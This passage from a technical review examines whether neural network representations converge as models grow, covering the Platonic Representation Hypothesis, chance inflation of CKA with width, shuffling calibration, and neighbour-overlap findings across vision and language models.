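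Feucht and colleagues showed this by transferring activations between prompts. When they took the part of a middle layer that holds the sum in "6 + 8 =" and inserted it into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". When they did the reverse, it tended to answer 14, or sometimes 114, and never a month. They identified 28 neurons in one layer that take part in the addition for months, weekdays, hours and plain numbers. These neurons follow cycles suited to decimal numbers, such as 2, 5 and 10, rather than the 12-month cycle.

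So a circular representation doesn't show that a model calculates on the circle. Llama-3.1-8B uses a different method from the small networks, but size may not be the reason. The small networks learned only modular addition, while Llama learned from general text, where ordinary addition is useful far more often than modular addition. Llama is also less reliable, with 82% accuracy on questions about months up to a year ahead, so it doesn't compute the same function.

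## Whether representations converge as models grow

Huh, Cheung and colleagues argue in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) that networks become more alike as they grow, and that the most capable ones are converging on a single representation. They still find it plausible that a dog detector with a million weights represents dogs quite differently from one with a billion, even if both fit the same training data.

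These positions are compatible, because the idea that representations converge with size covers three separate claims:

- Large models resemble each other more than small models do.
- Large models resemble small ones.
- Models that learn from different types of data, such as pictures and text, come to resemble each other.

Evidence for one of these claims does not necessarily support the others. For example, two dog detectors with a billion weights each could have nearly identical internal representations but share little with a detector that has a million weights.

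### The hypothesis and its evidence

According to the Platonic representation hypothesis, networks with different training goals and data are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, whose prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. Photographs and captions are like shadows of the same events, and a network that models either well enough would recover the structure of those events. The hypothesis goes further than the Anna Karenina picture, which doesn't require the shared representation to reflect reality.

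Huh and colleagues first compared 78 vision models with various architectures, training methods and datasets. They grouped the models by how well they did on a benchmark of visual tasks, then used photographs of places to measure neighbour overlap between the models in each group. The more capable groups had higher overlap.

This experiment sorted models by ability rather than size. Strong models may also have more similar training methods and data than weak ones, which could explain some of the overlap.

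A second experiment compared vision models with language models, using 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. The vision models processed the pictures, and the language models processed the captions. The researchers then compared each picture's ten nearest neighbours with those of its caption. The better a language model predicted text, the more its neighbours agreed with those of the vision models.

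The overlap reached 0.16, or an average of 1.6 shared neighbours out of ten. This is far above the chance level of about 0.01 but far below the maximum of 1. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a major difference that still needs explaining.

### Why larger models might converge

Huh and colleagues give several reasons to expect convergence. One is that models with more tasks to solve have fewer solutions available, as in the contravariance principle. The others concern model size more directly.

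The capacity argument rests on the assumption that one representation is best for a given training goal. A small network may be unable to reach it, so two small networks may learn different approximations. Large networks can represent more functions, so they are more likely to get close to the best representation and therefore to each other.

But a large network also has more ways to fit the same data, and the capacity argument doesn't rule out a billion-weight dog detector using a needlessly complicated one. Huh and colleagues argue that deep networks tend to find simple fits, and that this tendency is stronger in bigger networks. Some of it comes from techniques added to training, such as weight decay, but they think the tendency exists without them too.

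Both arguments have gaps. There may be no single best representation, and Braun and colleagues showed that two networks that learn the same simple function can still have different hidden layers unless training also favours something like small weights.

The capacity argument also gives no reason to expect small networks to match large ones. If only the large network can reach the best representation, the two should differ. On this view, the million-weight dog detector would probably differ inside from the billion-weight detectors, which would match only each other.

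Huh and colleagues also describe one representation that networks could converge on. In an idealized world, events follow one another in time, and each event has exactly one picture and one caption. A network learns to distinguish observations that occurred close together from observations picked at random. Its best solution gives two observations a and b the inner product

f(a) · f(b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a)P(b))] + constant

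Here P(a, b) is the probability that a and b occur close together, and P(a) and P(b) are their individual probabilities. If dogs and leashes occur together eight times as often as they would by chance, their inner product is log 8, or about 2.1, plus the constant. Since every event has one picture and one caption, this ratio is the same for pictures and captions. A vision network and a language network would therefore end up with the same table of inner products, apart from the constant.

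*Reality and Practice* accepts this mathematics and the observed convergence, but argues that neither supports the reference to Plato. The formula describes how often things occur together in the data, which depends largely on what people choose to photograph and write about. Drawing on Wittgenstein, the paper argues that networks converge on a system of human practices, which can change.

### Exceptions that Huh and colleagues list

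The calculation requires pictures and captions to carry the same information, which they rarely do. No caption fully conveys what it is like to watch a total solar eclipse, and a picture probably can't express "I believe in the freedom of speech". Huh and colleagues suggest that the information shared by the inputs and the capacity of each model limit how closely two models can match. In a preliminary test, more detailed captions increased the overlap between the representations of language and vision models.

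"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" acknowledges that the same convergence hasn't been observed in every field, and gives robotics as its main example. Some of the similarity between models could come from researchers' shared preferences or the hardware they all use, rather than from the structure of the world.

Their last exception matters most for dog detectors. The argument covers only systems that must do well on many tasks, because a system with one narrow purpose may do better with shortcuts that have little to do with reality. A network that only classifies images as "dog" or "not a dog" arguably has such a narrow purpose. The hypothesis applies more naturally to two general vision models that can both recognize dogs.

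### How width raises similarity by chance

Gröger, Wen and Brbić objected in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that some similarity scores increase with network size even when the networks have nothing in common.

A short calculation shows why this happens with CKA. Suppose two layers each have d neurons, and their activations for n photographs are independent random numbers with an average of 0 and a typical size of 1. CKA compares the tables of inner products S and T. A photograph's inner product with itself is a sum of d squares, so it is about d in both tables. For two different photographs, the products have random signs and mostly cancel, leaving a typical size of √d. Therefore

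Σ SᵢⱼTᵢⱼ ≈ n × d²

Σ Sᵢⱼ² ≈ n × d² + n² × d

CKA ≈ nd² / (nd² + n²d) = d / (n + d)

Only the n entries that compare a photograph with itself contribute to the first sum, because the others cancel. These entries are large in both tables whatever the networks have learned, and they dominate the score more as the layers get wider. Two unrelated layers with 1,024 neurons each have a CKA of about 0.5 when compared on 1,024 photographs.

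Neighbour overlap doesn't have this problem. If the two lists of neighbours are unrelated, each entry on one list has a k/(n − 1) chance of being on the other. For k = 10 and 1,024 photographs, that is about 1%, whatever the width of the networks.

| Widths of two unrelated layers | CKA by chance | Neighbour overlap by chance |
|---|---|---|
| 50 and 50 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| 50 and 5,000 | 0.20 | 0.01 |
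| 1,024 and 1,024 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| 5,000 and 5,000 | 0.83 | 0.01 |

So, by chance alone, two large networks would look much more alike than two small ones, and the similarity between a small and a large network would fall in between. One would expect the same pattern if large models were converging. The effect is normally weaker in real networks than in the table, because their activations usually vary mainly along a few directions, which makes a layer behave like a narrower one.

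### The best pair of layers and the shuffling correction

Depth inflates scores in another way. Researchers don't know in advance which layer of a language model should match which layer of a vision model, so they often compare every pair and report the highest score. Two networks with 12 layers each have 144 pairs, while networks with 40 and 80 layers have 3,200. Comparing more pairs raises the highest score expected by chance.

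Gröger and colleagues show that the expected excess grows at most with the square root of the logarithm of the number of pairs. If chance scores follow a bell curve, the limit for 144 pairs is about 3.2 standard deviations above the average, and the limit for 3,200 pairs is about 4.0. The increase is modest, but deeper models also tend to be wider, so the two effects add up.

To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the data. They keep the pictures in order but assign the captions at random, so that the picture of a poodle might go with a caption about a bridge. Then they repeat the entire analysis, including the search for the best pair of layers, and record the score. After many shuffles, they find the threshold τ that only about 5% of the scores exceed. The calibrated score is

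calibrated score = (observed score − τ) / (1 − τ)

or zero if the observed score is below τ. For example, a CKA of 0.6 with a threshold of 0.5 becomes 0.2. A perfect score stays at 1.

They applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using the same kind of Wikipedia data as Huh and colleagues. The correction lowered the correlation between CKA and the language models' ability from 0.86 to 0.45, but the correlation between neighbour overlap and ability stayed near 0.85. Comparing language models with video models gave a similar result.

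Gröger and colleagues therefore propose a narrower "Aristotelian" hypothesis that capable models increasingly agree on which inputs are neighbours, but not on the overall arrangement or exact distances. Their result doesn't undermine the main evidence for the original hypothesis, since Huh and colleagues relied on neighbour overlap and had themselves found only a very weak trend with CKA. The correlation of 0.45 is also still positive, though weaker than 0.86.

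### Relations and distances

Unlike neighbour overlap, CKA covers all pairs of inputs, not just close ones, and takes into account how similar each pair is. In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues investigated which of these differences explains why the trend in one measure survived calibration and the trend in the other mostly didn't.

Comparing two models' minimum spanning trees measures how similar their whole arrangements of inputs are, while ignoring exact distances. A minimum spanning tree is the set of links that connects all the inputs with the shortest possible total length. A tree for 1,024 inputs has 1,023 links, and the score is the share of links that the two trees have in common. After calibration, this score also generally increased with model size, and its rank correlation with neighbour overlap across the 204 pairs was 0.968.

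Next, they required distances to match as well. Each shared link counted in full only if the two models gave it the same relative length, and otherwise received the weight

weight = exp(−|log(length in model 1 / length in model 2)| / τ)

In this formula, τ sets how much mismatch to tolerate. If a husky and a malamute are 10% farther apart in one model than in the other, their link has a weight of 0.91 when τ is 1, 0.39 when τ is 0.1, and almost zero when τ is 0.01.

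| Tolerance τ | Share of neighbour score remaining | Share of tree score remaining |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 0.1 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

A stricter requirement necessarily lowers the scores, so the table alone is weak evidence. It is more informative that the scores also increased less with model size. You et al. conclude that models converge in how inputs are related, both locally and globally, but much less in the distances between them.

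Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, dispute the word "globally". Every minimum spanning tree contains the link from each input to its nearest neighbour. In the pairs of vision and language models they studied, these made up about 88% of the links that the two models' trees shared. The tree score is therefore mostly another measure of whether two models agree on nearest neighbours. The remaining links matched more often than chance, but there is no established trend with model size.

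Shi and colleagues also argue that the shuffling correction can remove a real trend in CKA. Suppose two models match best at layer 10, with a CKA of 0.5 and a chance level of 0.1, but the chance level at layer 30 is 0.4. Calibrated on its own, layer 10 would score (0.5 − 0.1)/0.9 = 0.44. But the correction to the maximum uses the highest chance level across layers, which reduces the score to (0.5 − 0.4)/0.6 = 0.17. If larger models have more layers with high chance levels, the correction lowers their scores more.

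In the LLaMA family of language models, correcting the maximum changed the correlation between model size and CKA from 0.68 to −0.85. When Shi and colleagues used a fixed middle or final layer instead, the corrected trend kept its original direction. They conclude that global convergence is still an open question. The loss of the CKA trend is therefore weaker evidence against the original hypothesis than it first appeared, although the inflation that prompted the correction is real.

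### From a thousand pictures to fifteen million

Neighbour overlap depends heavily on the number of inputs. Suppose 1% of pictures show dogs, and two models both group the dogs together but arrange them within the group in unrelated ways. Among 1,100 pictures there are 11 dogs, so a poodle's ten nearest neighbours are the other ten dogs in both models, and the overlap is 1. Among 1.1 million pictures there are 11,000 dogs, and the ten nearest to the poodle are unrelated in the two models. The expected overlap for the same two models is then about 0.001.

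Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, found a decline of this kind in real models when they compared DINOv2, a vision model, with OpenLLaMA, a language model. The overlap for k = 10 fell from 0.135 with 1,024 pictures and captions to 0.008 with 15 million. Each model found closer neighbours in the larger collection, but the two models usually found different ones. In one illustration, the vision model matches a picture of a car with one of another car in the same pose, while the language model matches the picture's caption with one about the same make of car.

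When Koepke and colleagues kept k at 1% of the collection as it grew, the overlap stayed stable. The original setting of ten neighbours among 1,024 pictures is also about 1%. They conclude that all the evidence for convergence, including the local agreement that survived Gröger and colleagues' correction, concerned broad categories. With a million pictures and k = 10, better language models also no longer matched vision models more closely, but they did when k was 1% of the collection.

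Shi and colleagues reply that at least part of the drop is an effect of scale. With more pictures, ten neighbours cover a smaller region, so the same measure becomes a stricter test. Koepke and colleagues agree that the test becomes stricter, but point out that identical representations would pass it at any scale. As a control, they measured pairs of models with the same type of data, such as DINOv2 and the vision part of CLIP, and still found overlaps between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections. At 15 million pictures, the overlap between vision and language is thousands of times the chance level but tiny compared with the overlap between two vision models.

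They then tested the limits of this agreement on ImageNet photographs with captions of up to 500 words. Under representational similarity analysis, which compares the distances between all pairs of inputs, vision and language models agreed only 51% to 58% as much as vision models agreed with each other. Under CKA, which depends mostly on the directions in which representations vary most, the figure was 83% to 92%. Lengthening the captions increased agreement until they reached somewhere between 100 and 250 words, then made little difference, so missing detail in the captions doesn't seem to explain the whole gap.

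Koepke and colleagues also evaluated 55 language models to check whether the trend continues in newer ones. Unlike in older models, similarity to the vision model levelled off in the newer models even as their scores on reasoning and knowledge tests kept rising. On two measures closer to plain text prediction, the old trend partly continued.

The choice of captions may explain some of this. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) compares language models with DINOv3, a newer vision model, using pictures with visually informative captions. Similarity then correlates at 0.73 with scores on a test of science questions, with or without calibration. The study suggests that similarity to vision models goes with knowledge about the world, not with general ability. This result is about the trend, so it doesn't contradict the finding that vision and language models still disagree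 on fine details.

### Whether size causes the convergence between data types

Larger language models usually train on more text, so their greater similarity to vision models may not come from size itself. In *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, Balestriero and LeCun (2026) argue that the training goal matters more.

Some networks are trained to give similar activations to two views of the same thing while keeping activations for different things spread out. Two separate captions of one scene share only the scene, but two parts of one caption also share that caption's choice of words. A network trained on parts of the same caption may therefore use some of its representation to encode wording, which has no counterpart in a picture.

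Balestriero and LeCun's theorem concerns a vision network and a text network trained on pairs of views that connect the same scenes with the same frequency. The theorem assumes that each picture or caption identifies its scene and that the best solution is unique up to a rotation. The two training problems are then identical when written in terms of scenes instead of pixels or words, so their best solutions are the same up to a rotation. Real captions leave out much of a scene, so the theorem describes an ideal case, but they also derive limits on the mismatch when the pairs differ.

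Balestriero and LeCun trained a text network with 109 million weights on pairs of captions describing the same scene. It reached an overlap of 0.184 with DINOv2 on the benchmark that Huh and colleagues used, while the best ordinary language model they tested, with 72 billion weights, reached 0.154. Training on captions prepares a network for this test better than training on general text, but that explains only part of the difference. A network trained to predict the next token on the same captions needed 42 times as many examples to reach the same overlap as one trained on pairs of captions.

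A model can therefore be hundreds of times smaller than another and still have representations closer to a vision model's. Increasing model size can make representations of different data types more similar, but it seems to be an inefficient way to do so. Even in the best result, more than eight of every ten neighbours don't match. *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* (2026) argues that no linear map can align existing vision and language representations, and predicts that larger models will have the same problem because pictures and text contain different information.

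A shared training goal can also make networks of the same size more alike. In *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained networks of one design to predict what happens next in simulated environments, giving each network features from a different vision model. In most environments, several of these networks became more alike during training. The network given ResNet features stayed different and did worst on most of the tasks.

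### Language models and untrained networks

Comparing language models with each other avoids the differences between pictures and text. In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) compared 16 language models with 1.5 to 72 billion weights on 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and common misconceptions.

Untrained models with random weights had an average CKA of 0.864 with each other, compared with 0.612 for trained models. Chance could explain much of the untrained models' score, since random activations in layers 3,000 neurons wide would have a CKA of about 0.79 on 800 problems. But neighbour overlap was also higher in untrained models, at 0.592 compared with 0.435, and the overlap expected by chance with five neighbours is below 1%. The representations in untrained language models, like those in untrained image networks, therefore reflect similarities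 in the inputs, presumably in wording and length.

The shuffling correction can't remove this kind of similarity. Shuffling breaks the link between the inputs, so it shows how alike two networks would look if they processed unrelated problems. To find out how much of the similarity is learned, researchers also have to compare the networks with untrained ones that process the same problems. This is probably less important when comparing pictures with captions, because pixels and words share few surface properties.

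Usama and Chang conclude that training makes language models less alike, whereas the Platonic hypothesis seems to predict the opposite. A more cautious conclusion is that training replaces one kind of similarity with another. Two untrained models may agree because both group problems by wording, while two trained models may agree less overall but more on subject matter. The averages don't separate similarity based on wording from similarity based on subject matter.

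They also found that similar representations didn't go together with similar reasoning:

- CKA was higher on problems that most models got wrong (0.897) than on those that most got right (0.830). In mathematics, the order was reversed.
- CKA was 0.875 in the layers before the models seemed to settle on an answer and 0.274 in the layers after that point.
- A classifier trained on one model's activations to predict whether that model would answer correctly had 66% accuracy on other models. But removing the directions it relied on changed only 1.5% to 5.5% of answers.

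The CKA scores are not corrected for chance inflation, which is worse in the comparison between hard and easy problems because it uses only about 200 of each. However, neighbour overlap was also higher for hard problems (0.645) than for easy ones (0.584). The classifier result is also weak. Always guessing the more common outcome would have been right 62.9% of the time, so the classifier had found little that the models could have used.

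In *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*, Wu and Khosla (2026) compared 16 language models by correlating their distances between sentences, first for all pairs and then mainly for close ones. The correlation was about 0.53 for all pairs but only about 0.10 within the smallest neighbourhoods. Some of this drop may occur because close pairs differ little in distance, which tends to lower a correlation.

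This result is compatible with Gröger and colleagues' apparently opposite finding, that local agreement survived and global agreement didn't. Gröger and colleagues tested whether agreement increases with ability, while Wu and Khosla measured how high it is. Agreement on the overall layout can be high in all models without increasing, while agreement on neighbours increases from a low level.

Language models do sometimes agree on details. Koepke and colleagues compared how six language models arranged captions within a single ImageNet class and found correlations between 0.94 and 0.98. Captions of similar photographs may allow fewer reasonable arrangements than sentences from the web. The two studies also used different models, so the level of agreement between language models depends on what researchers compare as well as how they measure it.

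### Small models compared with large ones

Most of these studies don't compare small models with large ones at all.

| Study | What it compares | Claim it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Huh and colleagues, first experiment | Vision models of similar ability | Strong models resemble each other more than weak ones do |
| Huh and colleagues, second experiment | Vision models with language models | Different data types converge |
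| Gröger and colleagues | Vision and video models with language models | Different data types converge |
| You and colleagues | Vision and video models with language models | Different data types converge |
| Koepke and colleagues | Mainly vision models with language models | Different data types converge, with one control pair of a smaller and a larger language model |
| Balestriero and LeCun | Text networks with vision models | Different data types converge |
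| Usama and Chang | Language models of mixed sizes | Language models resemble each other, without separating large pairs from mixed ones |
| Wu and Khosla | Language models of mixed sizes | Language models resemble each other, without separating large pairs from mixed ones |

Comparisons between models trained on different data types can't fill this gap. Suppose that, on average, a small language model shares 1 of its ten nearest neighbours with a vision model, and a large language model shares 1.6. The two language models could still share anywhere from 0 to 9.4 neighbours with each other. The large model can therefore be more similar to the vision model whether or not it is similar to the small one.

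The most direct evidence comes from Koepke and colleagues' control pair of OpenLLaMA models, one with 3 billion weights and the other with 13 billion. The neighbour overlap between these two models remained strong in collections of a million or more pictures, while the overlap between vision and language models fell almost to zero. So a model can share much of its fine structure with another more than four times its size. But both models belong to the same family, and the overlap across all the control pairs ranged from 0.35 to 0.62, which means that 38% to 65% of neighbours differed.

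It isn't clear that size accounts for those differences without a comparison to pairs of models that differ only in their seed. The size ratio between the models is also small. The two dog detectors that Huh and colleagues describe differ in size by a factor of a thousand, and none of these studies reports a separate score for a pair that far apart.
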